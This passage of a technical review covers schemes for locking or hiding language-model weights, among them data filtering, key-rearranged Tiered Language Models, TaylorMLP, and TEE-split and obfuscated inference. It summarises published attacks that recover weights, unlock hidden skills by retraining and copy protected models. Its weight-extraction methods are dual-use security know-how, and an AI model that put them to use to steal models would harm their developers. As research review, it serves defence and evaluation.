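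The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on text from which they had removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In one version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models performed much worse on the target topics and as well as the unfiltered model on everything else.

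The filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 weight updates on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. This was more than ten times better than the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison, which are added after the main training. They quote an earlier finding that could explain the difference, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place underneath. A filtered model has no underlying ability in the removed subject to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

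*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern across the wider field. Designers often report that a safeguard added after training withstands thousands of retraining examples, but even the best safeguards fail within several hundred steps when outside teams test them. Outside teams have likewise broken white-box ciphers that their designers had presented as secure.

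When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could still use it to answer. Some safeguards added after training helped against this, but nothing they tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and give it documents to consult. Filtering limits only what a model learns in training, so it protects less when the missing material is easy to find.

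The review also reports that filtering seems to help when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, but has done little to prevent tendencies such as toxic language or to limit knowledge of narrower scientific topics. One attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody knows yet whether filtering can separate closely entwined skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Larger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from each document.

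Even 10,000 steps would cost an attacker little money. The review estimates that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable text to train on may be harder, but it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. O'Brien and colleagues' models also performed well below the best models of their size. The researchers stopped training once a model answered half of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter.

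Filtering doesn't suit the medical assistant on the phone, because a filtered model has no medical expertise for a PIN to unlock. Paying customers would need a second model or an extra set of weights, which they could copy. A password-locked model serves those customers from a single file, but the file has to contain the expertise, so retraining can recover it. With keyed weights, El Feghali and colleagues try to keep the single file while making the public version respond to retraining more like a model that never had the skill.

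## Experiments on keys that rearrange a model's weights

The Tiered Language Model of El Feghali and colleagues is the closest published proposal to the PIN-locked medical assistant. Anyone can download the complete weights and run them as an ordinary model, and a secret key rearranges the same weights into a more capable one. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues also kept two behaviours in one file, but every weight stayed in place for both, and a few good examples were often enough to bring out the stronger behaviour. The Tiered Language Model instead puts some of its weights where the public model can't use them.

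### One classifier inside another

An earlier version of the idea hid one image classifier inside another. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, shuffled the parameters of every layer with a secret key and trained the network in both orders at once:

L = L_public(h) + L_secret(h_π)

h is the network in its public order, and h_π is the same parameters in the secret order π. A standard classifier learned one task in each order, such as recognising everyday objects in one and traffic signs in the other, with almost no loss of accuracy on either. With four tasks in four orders, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each. These networks stored a few extra parameters for every key, which would reveal the secret. Without these extra parameters, the four-task network lost up to 3.3 points of accuracy.

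The researchers assumed an inspector who has the network and knows everything except the key, even what the secret task might be. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any reordering of a given network does a given task well enough, so no efficient method is likely to work on every network. But this is a worst-case result. The proof encodes hard logic puzzles as very simple linear models, and a network trained in the ordinary way could be much easier to inspect.

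Reordering parameters can also give a network most of a skill it wasn't trained on, if the order can be chosen freely. Guo and colleagues took a network trained on only one set of photographs and reordered its parameters to resemble those of a second network, trained on a different set. The reordered network scored 90.6% on the second set, against 93.35% for a network trained on it. Reordering alone can't explain what a Tiered Language Model does, because its key is only a few kilobytes long and the developers choose it before the private training starts, so whatever the key unlocks has to be in the weights.

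Guo and colleagues suggest that the secret order could come from a password short enough to remember. An attacker with the file could then guess the password offline, as with a PIN.

### Training both arrangements together

In the version with 650 million parameters, the key swaps 2,742 pairs of neurons and five pairs of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. Together, the swapped neurons and heads hold about 5% of the parameters.

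When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped the same proportion of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an already trained open model, its score on the MMLU multiple-choice questions fell from 74.7% to 50.8%, about halfway to the 25% expected from guessing. Their own models therefore had to learn both arrangements from the start.

The first stage uses ordinary web text. For each batch, the program measures the prediction error ℓ of the public arrangement θ and of the keyed arrangement C_K(θ). It then uses different gradients for different parameters:

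for the parts that the key moves: ∇ℓ(C_K(θ))

for everything else: ½∇ℓ(θ) + ½∇ℓ(C_K(θ))

The gradient, ∇, gives the effect of each parameter on the error, and training uses it to adjust the parameters so that the error falls. For the parameters that the key moves, training uses only the gradient from the keyed arrangement. These parameters are in the wrong places in the public arrangement, so training adjusts the other 95% to compensate for them.

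At this point the file contains no secret. Both arrangements are ordinary English models of similar quality, and both can continue a recipe for tomato sauce sensibly. The private material comes in a second stage, in which the developers train only the parts that the key moves:

L = ℓ_private(C_K(θ)) + β · KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

The first term is the keyed arrangement's error on the private text. The second penalizes drift in the public arrangement. It uses KL, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to compare that arrangement's predictions on public text before the private training, p_before, with its current predictions, p_now. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty and was 0.1 in the main experiments. With a smaller β, the keyed arrangement learned more of the private material, but the public arrangement drifted further. The full formula also includes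 a small penalty on large weights.

Unlike the training for password-locked models, this formula doesn't teach the public arrangement to answer badly. A Tiered Language Model with private Spanish training is bad at Spanish in its public arrangement because that arrangement never learned to use the parts that hold the Spanish. This is a good reason to expect it to resist retraining better than a password-locked model, though only an experiment can show how much.

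### What the key unlocked

The researchers tried three kinds of private material.

| Private material | Parameters | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish web text | 180 and 650 million | coherent but imperfect Spanish | English or repeated fragments |
| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | coherent answers to instructions | poor, repetitive answers |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | perfect recall | no recall |

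Portuguese gave much the same result as Spanish. In each case the public model's performance on public text stayed almost unchanged.

The key makes a clear difference, but these models are small enough that even the unlocked versions are weak. When the researchers entered the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the larger model with its key completed the sentence in good Spanish, describing the capital as one of the cities of the province of Madrid. Without the key, it kept repeating the start of the sentence.

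One model file can have several locks. The researchers gave a model with 180 million parameters three keys, each of which moves a different 5% of the parameters, and trained it on German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. The first key unlocks German, adding the second also unlocks Turkish, and adding the third also unlocks Spanish. The model retained the earlier languages after the later training, and the public model hardly changed.

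Running both arrangements on every batch roughly doubles the computation in the first stage. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran the keyed arrangement on only one batch in twenty, which reduced the extra computation to 5%, and the keyed model was nearly as good. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error. A developer could probably accept both increases, but there is less evidence for the one-in-twenty method because the main experiments ran both arrangements on every batch.

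The keys are small. In the most compact encoding, the smaller model's key takes up 5.85 KiB, and the researchers estimate that a key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 266 KiB. An adapter that taught the smaller model as much Spanish would take up about 3 MiB.

### Three attacks on the biographies

El Feghali and colleagues tested the lock by attacking the smaller model after it had memorised the biographies. Each of the 400 invented people has an age and a unique profession, hobby and salary. The salaries are unrounded amounts such as $83,472, so a model can't score well by guessing round numbers. The researchers gave the model three statements about a person and counted its answer as correct only if it completed the fourth exactly.

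In the first attack, the attacker lacks the key but has half of the biographies, and retrains the public model on them. For comparison, the researchers retrained an ordinary model and a Tiered Language Model with no private training in the same way. All three models learned the 200 available biographies within a few passes through the data. On the other 200, all three scored zero even after 100 passes, including the attacked model, which already had those biographies in its weights.

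The second attack assumes that part of the key has leaked. The researchers applied random selections of the correct swaps, from 5% of the key to all of it, and averaged the accuracy over 100 selections at each step. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

El Feghali and colleagues compare this to the behaviour of a cryptographic secret. The comparison is only partly right, because an AES key with one wrong bit is useless, whereas a key to this model apparently starts to work while some of the swaps are still missing. But nobody will get nine-tenths of the swaps right by chance. This result is more reassuring than the one for the IDEA image classifiers, some of which still worked fairly well with a slightly wrong key. However, it covers only memorised facts, and the researchers did not report what a partial key does for Spanish or for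 following instructions.

The third attack had some success because, after private training, the neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. The researchers ranked the parts of the network by size and selected the smallest, taking as many as the key moves, a number that a real attacker might not know. They report an F1 score of about 54%, which combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of targets found. These shares are equal here because the number of selections matches the number of targets, so about 54% of the selections were correct, compared with about 5% for random selection. The score was 52% for the Spanish model and at most 41% for the model with three keys.

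Weight sizes therefore partly reveal which parts the key moves, but not the pairs it swaps, which make up the key. The researchers point out that the number of possible pairings is enormous and that even 90% of the correct swaps unlocked almost nothing. They acknowledge that a stronger attack could use the fingerprint to narrow its search, and suggest that future training could try to even out the sizes.

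### Locked facts and locked skills

El Feghali and colleagues describe the zero in their retraining test as a sharp contrast with password-locked models, whose lock could be bypassed with a modest amount of private data. That comparison changes both the lock and the material behind it. In the password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues mostly locked skills, such as writing code, while the new test locked arbitrary facts.

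One good program can restore a locked model's general ability to code, but knowing one person's salary doesn't help a model work out another's. Even a model with no lock would score zero on the other 200 biographies if it had never seen them, as the two comparison models did.

The test still has some value. When Deeb and Roger ran the same kind of test on supposedly forgotten facts, retraining on some facts often brought back others, even when the model had been trained to hide only certain facts. In one experiment, they taught a model invented birthdays, then trained it to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

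If the Tiered Language Model had simply been trained not to output its biographies, the first attack would probably have recovered some of them. It recovered none, which is evidence that rearranging the weights works differently from that kind of training.

Failing to recover facts by retraining a model isn't evidence that they are absent. Deeb and Roger warn that their retraining test can miss information that is still in the weights, such as when each fact is hidden in a separate place. For example, retraining the Tiered Language Model recovered none of the 200 biographies, even though the key brings out all of them.

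In the earlier password experiments, the closest equivalent to locked facts was a set of multiple-choice questions, many of which depend on knowledge, and retraining unlocked those. This somewhat favours the keyed design. However, the password-locked models had about forty times as many parameters and had learned most of their knowledge in their original training, whereas the biographies were added at the end.

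A fair comparison would put the same material behind both kinds of lock, in models of the same size. For a skill such as Spanish, it would also need a similar model that had never learned the language, to show whether the model with hidden Spanish improves faster. El Feghali and colleagues have models with locked Spanish and instruction following but report no retraining attack on either. Until someone tries this, the claim that keyed weights resist retraining applies to facts like those in the biographies and is a conjecture for skills.

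In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a different design. They trained a model with extra groups of neurons, called modules, for sensitive subjects. Text on a subject mainly updates that subject's module, and the developer can delete the module before giving the model to someone. In a model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code.

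Each model's score is how far an ordinary model had got through its training when it predicted the restricted text equally well. A score of 1 means the restricted model does as well as the finished ordinary one. With the modules deleted, the average score was 0.54. Retraining on restricted text raised this to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for models whose original training data had been filtered to remove the restricted subjects. A method meant to remove the subjects from a finished model gave a lower score at first, 0.46, but the same retraining raised it to 0.91. In the largest models tested, with 5 billion parameters, deletion and filtering gave almost identical results for virology.

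Roland and colleagues say these scores may not capture everything that matters in practical tasks, since they measure only how well a model predicts text. Still, the test covers whole subjects and includes the comparison that the Tiered Language Models lack for skills. The result doesn't transfer to those models, because a deleted module is no longer in the file for a key to unlock.

The medical assistant contains both kinds of material. Unpublished trial results or a private list of patients would resemble the biographies, so the existing test is encouraging for them. Interpreting symptoms and explaining treatments are closer to skills, and much of the knowledge they need is in textbooks, which an attacker could use for retraining.

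### The designers' own tests

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that their three attacks can establish little. They name several more demanding kinds of attack that they did not try, offer no cryptographic proof, and say that the result for partial keys is not a formal guarantee. Larger models might also leak in ways that smaller ones don't, and the largest one they tested is about a fortieth the size of the model PrismML fitted onto an iPhone.

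One argument for the Tiered Language Model is that it has too many possible keys to search, but this only rules out blind guessing. The same argument has a particularly poor record among white-box ciphers. White-box AES also had far too many possible encodings to search, and the 2004 attack succeeded without searching them all. No one has shown a comparable weakness in the Tiered Language Model.

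No outside team appears to have published an attack on the design or a replication of it since the paper came out in June 2026. Less than six months without a published break is weak evidence that the design is secure, especially for a research prototype that protects nothing valuable.

The research group has released a series of models, with between 20 and 650 million parameters, that outsiders can study. The model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* describes a "secret" key that is in the same public folder as the weights. Applying the key once gives the keyed model, and applying it again restores the public one exactly. This makes the model useful for studying how the two arrangements of the weights relate, but it apparently holds no private material to recover, since the card lists only web text as training data.

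### Passing on the key

An authorised user can defeat the lock by sending someone the key, which none of the three attacks involves. The key to the larger model is about 13 KiB, small enough to email, and it opens every copy of that release because everyone downloads the same weights. The developer can't withdraw the key from people who already have it and the weights. If many customers share one key, the developer also can't tell from a leaked copy who leaked it. The IDEA classifiers avoided this last problem because each customer received a separately trained network, but doing the same here would mean giving up the single public file.

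El Feghali and colleagues say that real use would need careful key management. However, key management would not stop a phone's owner from copying the unlocked weights out of memory.

It is also unclear what a developer would gain by using such a key instead of encrypting an adapter. The researchers prefer a key because servers run more efficiently when all users share one set of weights, a key takes less storage, and they want outsiders to be able to study the whole model. The first reason hardly matters on a phone with one user, and an adapter of a few megabytes adds little to a download of several gigabytes. In the Spanish experiment, an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model performed about as well as the keyed version. A developer could include such an adapter in the download, encrypted with AES under a long random key. Paying customers could still copy it after unlocking it,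 as they can with keyed weights, but protection against everyone else would depend on a cipher that outsiders have tried to break for decades.

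## Tests of scrambled weights on users' devices

A customer with the PIN can copy the weights once the phone has unlocked them, whether the developer encrypted the file or rearranged it with a key. Some designers try to prevent this by distributing the weights in a scrambled form that the device can run directly. They hope that nobody can recover the original weights from it.

Most of these schemes leave the model's full ability available from the start, unlike the lock in the PIN example. The owner wants to stop the user from making an independent copy, retraining it or running it at full speed. If such a scheme worked, a developer could unlock the medical assistant for a paying customer without handing over the weights.

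### A deliberately slow version

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes TaylorMLP, a way to release something like a trial version of a language model. Anyone can run this version on private data and get the same answers as the original, but several times more slowly. Users who want full speed have to ask the developer for the original weights.

TaylorMLP protects layers that multiply their input by some weights, pass the result through a smooth curve and multiply again. It replaces the curve with a Taylor series, a sum of rising powers that approximates a curve near a chosen point:

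yᵢ ≈ Σₙ ⟨Θᵢₙ, (z − z₀)ⁿ⟩, for n = 0 to N

Here z is the input to the curve, z₀ is the chosen point, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The file contains the numbers Θ, which combine the original weights with properties of the curve.

A larger N makes the answers more accurate and the model slower. With N = 8, Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% on the MMLU questions, the same as the original model, but took about ten times as long to produce each token. With N = 0, it ran almost at full speed but did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues describe the usual slowdown as fourfold to eightfold.

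They concluded that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from the released numbers. Their evidence was an attempt to rebuild the hidden weights of Mistral 7B by fine-tuning, which produced a model that scored 7.8% on average, against 46.1% for the original. But fine-tuning is only one way to attack the scheme, and they gave no formal definition of security.

### Three definitions of a secure release

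In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) supplied definitions and tested TaylorMLP against them. In their notation, W is the original weights, and Run(W, x) is the model's answer to input x. The developer publishes W′ = Release(sk, W), where sk is a secret key if the scheme has one. Users compute Run′(pk, W′, x), where pk is a public key. A scheme is correct if Run and Run′ give the same answer, allowing for a small difference.

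Each definition describes a game, and a scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has at most a negligible advantage in it.

- **Weight recovery:** the attacker gets pk and W′, outputs W*, and wins if W* is almost equal to W.
- **Efficient inference:** the attacker gets pk, W′ and a random input x. He wins by producing the same answer as Run′(pk, W′, x) with less computation than Run′ needs.
- **Indistinguishability:** the attacker gets two different sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, trained on the same data, and a release W′ made from one of them at random. He has to say which. His advantage is 2|Pr[correct] − ½|, which is zero for a coin flip.

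Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme is secure against weight recovery if it is secure in either the efficient-inference game or the indistinguishability game. An attacker who recovered W could win the first game by running W at full speed, or the second by comparing W with W₀ and W₁. The proof for efficient inference assumes that recovering W and running it once takes much less computation than one slow run of the released model.

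Yang and colleagues don't prove the reverse implications. An attacker might, for example, compress the released model into a faster one without finding W. The researchers therefore consider security against weight recovery too weak to be a practical guarantee, but useful for showing that a scheme is broken.

Indistinguishability, however, may be impossible for any working scheme to achieve. Two separately trained models will usually answer some prompts differently, and a correct release has to reproduce those answers. An attacker who holds both originals could run the release on a few prompts and see which original it matches, unless the definition allows the attacker too little computation even for that. Indistinguishability obfuscation avoids this problem by comparing only programs that behave identically.

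TaylorMLP fails even the weight-recovery test. Yang and colleagues applied it to six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected parameters to within 1% of their true values. Recovering the largest model's parameters took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor and cost an estimated 22 cents. TaylorMLP uses no secret key, so its security depended entirely on how hard it was to work out the original weights from the published numbers.

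Ten minutes is longer than most single answers take, even with the slowdown, so the proof's condition on running time doesn't strictly hold for one short prompt. This hardly matters in practice, because an attacker has to recover the weights only once and can then run the model at full speed.

### Permission for every prompt

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheme closer to a PIN lock. For each prompt x, the user sends the model's owner a short code h(x) computed from the prompt and gets back a permission token made with the owner's secret key. The model on the user's device should answer well only if the token matches the prompt.

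They require that an attacker who has the file and some permitted answers can neither build a separate model that answers a new prompt about as well as the original nor forge a token for a new prompt. The first requirement suits the case of an attacker who holds the device better than Yang and colleagues' weight-recovery game does, because it counts any model with similar answers as a successful copy.

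A simple token check around an ordinary model fails because the attacker can remove the check. Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would meet both requirements, but nobody can run it on a language model. They also prove that, under any scheme, an attacker with enough permitted answers can train a good copy. Their practical version, OML 1.0, puts identifying fingerprints in the model and relies on financial penalties for misuse, so it discourages unauthorised use but doesn't prevent it.

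*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes KeyObf, which ties scrambled weights to a user's key without any secure hardware. KeyObf multiplies the weights in one layer by a secret factor α, then corrects for this in a later layer by multiplying by 1/α. Part of the correction is in the file and the rest comes from the user's key, so the model computes the wrong values without the key.

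Song and colleagues allow for the possibility that tampering will defeat the program's own key check, which is realistic for a phone. They also assume that paying customers will not share their keys. Code lifting remains possible because a customer with a key has everything needed to run the model on an ordinary device. The evidence for the scheme's security comes from the researchers' own experiments.

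### Sharing the work with secure hardware

The designs with the most outside testing keep a secret in secure hardware. Running the whole model there would hide the weights, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times. Designers therefore run only the lighter steps there and leave the heavy multiplication to the device's ordinary graphics processor, whose memory the owner can read.

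Suppose a layer has to multiply an input X by secret weights W. The protected part hides W by adding a mask R and gives the ordinary processor the sum:

W̃ = W + R

The ordinary processor multiplies and returns

XW̃ = XW + XR

The protected part has R, so it can compute XR and subtract it to get the correct result, XW. The device's owner sees W̃ but never W.

If R is a full table of independent random numbers, it hides W well. But computing XR then takes as much work as computing XW, so the protected part could do the whole multiplication itself with no more work. The scheme saves time only if R has some pattern that makes XR quick to compute, and an attacker may be able to find the same pattern.

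A common choice is a low-rank mask, R = ABᵀ, where A and B are tall, narrow tables with r columns each. The protected part computes XA, then multiplies the result by Bᵀ. In BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, many weight tables are 768 by 768. Multiplying one row of input by such a table takes 589,824 multiplications. Removing a mask with r = 2 takes 3,072, or 1/192 as many.

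Masking the input involves the same trade-off. In some systems, the protected part adds random numbers m to a layer's input to hide how it has shuffled the values, then subtracts their effect, mW, from the output. Computing mW for fresh random numbers is slow, so designers store a small set of masks with their effects and combine them in random proportions. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show that these combinations are too predictable. They recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama-3 8B model in about six minutes and report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They compare the flaw to the well-known cryptographic mistake of reusing a key.

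### The first systematic test

Zhang and colleagues reviewed designs published between 2018 and 2023 and sorted them into five types. Four types kept part of the model in secure hardware: the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights or a random selection of layers. The fifth kept only the lighter computations there and scrambled the weights sent to the ordinary processor.

The tests covered one design of each type, using image classifiers that were small by today's standards. The attacker had a public model of the same kind, any weights the design exposed, and the protected model's answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of its training data. For comparison, a second attacker had the same public model and answers but no exposed weights. The second attacker's result is the black-box baseline, which is the best a split design can achieve.

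Averaged over twelve combinations of model and dataset, copies made with the exposed weights were between 3.76 and 4.28 times as accurate as the baseline. With no protection, the ratio was also 4.28. For example, one classifier scored 95.91% on small colour photographs. The black-box attacker's copy scored 19.88%, while copies made against the five designs scored between 87.55% and 93.94%.

Putting more of the model in secure hardware helped, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much was enough. When they protected the last layers of one classifier, they had to include the entire network to reach the baseline on two datasets, but only 39% of the computation on the other two.

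They traced the weakness to training each model on private data before splitting it, because the training changed weights throughout the network. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves an unchanged public model on the ordinary processor and trains small private additions that stay in secure hardware. The exposed weights therefore contain no private training and little to steal. Attackers' copies of these models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline, and the protected part needed less than a tenth of the computation that earlier designs needed for similar security.

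*SLIP* (2024) also withholds part of the model, but it divides a finished model. A server or secure hardware keeps the small portion of the weights that matters most to the model's answers, and the device does most of the computation with the rest. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) adds formal definitions and security proofs for the exchange between the two sides. One of its definitions requires that the exposed portion be no more useful for copying the model than black-box access. The designs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments failed to meet this condition.

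### A repair and its security argument

Later designers focused on scrambling the exposed weights better. In 2025, the paper *Game of Arrows* broke several schemes that shuffled and rescaled weights. It proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which adds a rank-1 mask to the weights as well as shuffling and rescaling them. The paper argued that undoing this scrambling was as hard as the lattice problem LWE (learning with errors).

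*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that ArrowCloak's security argument runs in the wrong direction. To base a scheme's security on LWE, a designer must show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. ArrowCloak's designers instead rewrote their scheme to look like an LWE problem. At most, this would show that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, so there could still be an easier attack.

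Liu and colleagues used an easier attack that needed only the scrambled weights and the public model the owner had started from, without any queries to the protected model. In six tests, they recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order of the weights. Their reconstructed text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The whole attack took under 12 seconds for BERT-Base.

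A stronger mask did reduce what the attacker got. Liu and colleagues raised r in steps on BERT-Base, using a task with two possible answers:

| Mask rank r | Agreement with the original | Multiplications to remove the mask, as a share of the layer's own |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95.5% | 17% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 33% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 67% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 133% |

The last column follows from the sizes of the tables in a 768-by-768 layer. Agreement falls to the level of a coin flip only at r = 512, where removing the mask takes more multiplications than the layer itself, so the protected part would do less work by performing the whole multiplication without a mask.

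### Four operations with a common weakness

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested whether the problem with ArrowCloak was specific to its design or more general. Their September 2026 paper, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the scrambling in seven published schemes consists of just four operations.

| Operation | Scrambled weights | Schemes that use it |
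|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the columns | WΠ | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Rescale each column | WD | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| Change a few entries | W + S | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Add a low-rank mask | W + L | LoRO, ArrowCloak |

They also proved that any sequence of these operations, however long, reduces to one form:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

Applying more rounds of the same operations therefore only changes the numbers in this form, so Zhou and colleagues could test the whole family by attacking the general form.

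All four operations leak information about the directions of the columns. Each column of a weight table is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Shuffling reorders the arrows and rescaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. The two masks do, but a mask that takes little computation to remove preserves much of the information about the original directions.

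Zhou and colleagues used this leak to copy four models, three for language and one for images, on classification tasks. They tested each model under five published schemes and the general form. The copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the black-box baseline and 91.1% for an attacker with the plain weights. The scrambling therefore gave almost no protection against this attack.

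The same experiment shows why the schemes had looked secure. The scrambled weights averaged only about 40% when used unchanged, which is worse than the black-box baseline. A designer who tested only this attack would have concluded that the weights were useless to a thief.

In these experiments, the attacker knew which public model the owner had started from and had labelled examples for the task, up to 1% as many as in the original training set. The models had between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters, so the largest was smaller than many that people now run on phones. The main accuracy figures come from a single run of each experiment. Zhou and colleagues tested the models on sorting inputs into categories, where a copy needs to get only one label right, not on writing the long answers that a medical assistant would give.

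Several of the schemes change their secret masks for security. Changing masks regularly is normally good practice, but here it can weaken the protection. Each change gives the device's owner another scrambled version of the same weights, and comparing versions can reveal more than any single version does.

Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another, so that no exposed column points in an original direction. Their attack on the repaired scheme produced copies no better than the baseline on average, and the repair took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. But they didn't adapt the attack, which they had designed for the older schemes, and they explicitly don't claim general security. Results also varied around the average. On one task, the copy of a 490-million-parameter model scored 66.9%, against a baseline of 51.2%.

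ArrowCloak also stopped the attack its designers had in mind. Someone who knows how the new repair works needs to try to defeat it.

### The help that a public base model gives

Most of these attacks depend on the secret model being a fine-tuned version of a public one. Developers usually fine-tune a public model on private data because training from scratch is expensive. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, so the public model closely approximates the secret one. An attacker can use the public model as a reference to make sense of the scrambled weights and as the starting point for his copy.

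The attacker also needs less from the scrambled weights, because he already has the public model's abilities. The scheme protects only what the private training added. The medical version of SudoLM had the same limitation.

A developer who trains a model from scratch and never releases a closely related model would deprive attackers of this reference, and the attacks by Zhou and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues have not been shown to work without it. But keeping the base model private doesn't make a weak scheme secure. Yang and colleagues recovered TaylorMLP's parameters from the release alone, and Saini and colleagues say their attack needs no public model either.

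### How far this repeats the history of white-box ciphers

In both fields, designers weakened a strong form of protection to make it practical. White-box designers encoded half-bytes because tables for whole bytes were too large, and designers of split models use patterned masks because full random ones are too slow. Both groups showed that the obvious attacks failed, and outsiders then found regularities the designers had overlooked. Zhou and colleagues' general form also has a parallel in white-box cryptography, where a supposedly new AES design turned out to be equivalent to the original one.

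Someone attacking a fine-tuned model can often start from the public base model, whose weights are nearly right and already work fairly well. Past attacks on white-box cryptography had no real equivalent. An attacker on white-box AES knows the algorithm but isn't given a nearly correct key. Zhou and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the copy came within five percentage points of the original, whereas a cipher key has to be exact.

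These differences make scrambled weights easier to attack than a cipher in some respects. But designers of split models have the advantage of knowing a mask that works, though it is slow. Faster secure hardware could make that mask practical or remove the need for a mask altogether, whereas no secure version of white-box AES is known, even one too slow for today's computers.

For the medical assistant, these results mainly concern the customer who has the PIN. If the developer also encrypts the scrambled weights under a long random key, nobody without that key can begin these attacks. Once the customer unlocks the model, only the scrambling would protect it, and the published schemes that outsiders have tested gave little protection against a customer determined to make a copy.

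## What products in use show, and what secure hardware adds

Most of the schemes described so far were research designs that protected little of value. Companies have also put secrets into software on customers' machines to protect things people wanted to copy.

### Copy protection

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted films on DVDs, and every licensed player, including programs for home computers, carried a key to decrypt them. Programmers obtained a key from a software player and in 1999 released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. The keys were only 40 bits long, and cryptanalysts soon found ways to decrypt a disc without any player's key. Because CSS had a badly hidden key and a weak cipher, it is poor evidence about how long a well-hidden key to a strong cipher would stay secret. The industry could withdraw a player's key from future discs, but it couldn't change the discs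 people already owned.

Google's Widevine, which protects streamed video, is a better test of white-box cryptography. Its lowest security level, L3, runs entirely in software. An outsider published an attack on L3's white-box scheme in October 2020. Streaming services commonly send only lower-resolution video to L3 devices, so a break at that level does them less harm.

### Thirteen keys from six vendors

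The same white-box scheme was also used in chip design. Chip designers buy ready-made components from other companies as encrypted files, which a design tool on the buyer's computer decrypts. These files commonly use the IEEE 1735 format. The component's author encrypts it with AES under a random session key, then encrypts the session key with the RSA public key of each tool that may open it. Each tool contains its matching private key.

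Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021), in *How Not to Protect Your IP*, examined tools from six vendors and recovered every private key in them.

| Tool | Protection around the keys | Keys recovered | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Quartus Prime | none of note | 1 | 1 hour |
| Cadence Xcelium | none of note | 2 | 1 hour |
| Lattice Radiant | none of note | 1 | 3 hours |
| Siemens ModelSim | white-box RSA | 3 | 3 days |
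| Microsemi Libero | obfuscation, anti-debugging, white-box RSA | 1 | 1 week |
| Xilinx Vivado | obfuscation, anti-debugging, white-box RSA | 5 | 2 weeks |

The reverse engineers were a master's student with eight years' experience analysing programs and a doctoral student in hardware security. A cryptographer with 25 years' experience helped with the white-box schemes. They found that only the obfuscation of the surrounding code delayed them much. Once they understood a white-box scheme, they could extract its key within seconds.

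The Xilinx scheme hid most of its keys behind a secret ordering of 32 values. There are more than 2^117 possible orderings, and Speith and colleagues think the designers chose 32 values to make guessing infeasible. The researchers didn't have to guess, because the scheme's tables revealed the ordering. They also used code lifting on the commercial Siemens and Xilinx tools, copying the decryption routines into their own programs, which could decrypt protected components before anyone had extracted a key.

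The weakness spread widely because the standard recommends using the same key in every copy of a tool, so a key taken from one customer's computer opens files meant for every customer. Most components also support several tools, and each component is only as safe as the least protected of them. With these keys, Speith and colleagues could decrypt almost all the protected components in use across the industry. They also confirmed that Widevine used the same white-box scheme as Xilinx, which suggests that both bought it from a third company.

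Few tool vendors sell components themselves, so they had little reason to spend money protecting other companies' designs. If a model developer relies on someone else's app to guard the weights, the app's maker could also have little reason to spend money protecting them.

All six vendors acknowledged the findings, and when the paper came out each had updated its tools or was working on it. The IEEE, the engineering association that published IEEE 1735, declined several offers to discuss the attacks. In its letters, it insisted on calling the document a "recommended practice" rather than a standard.

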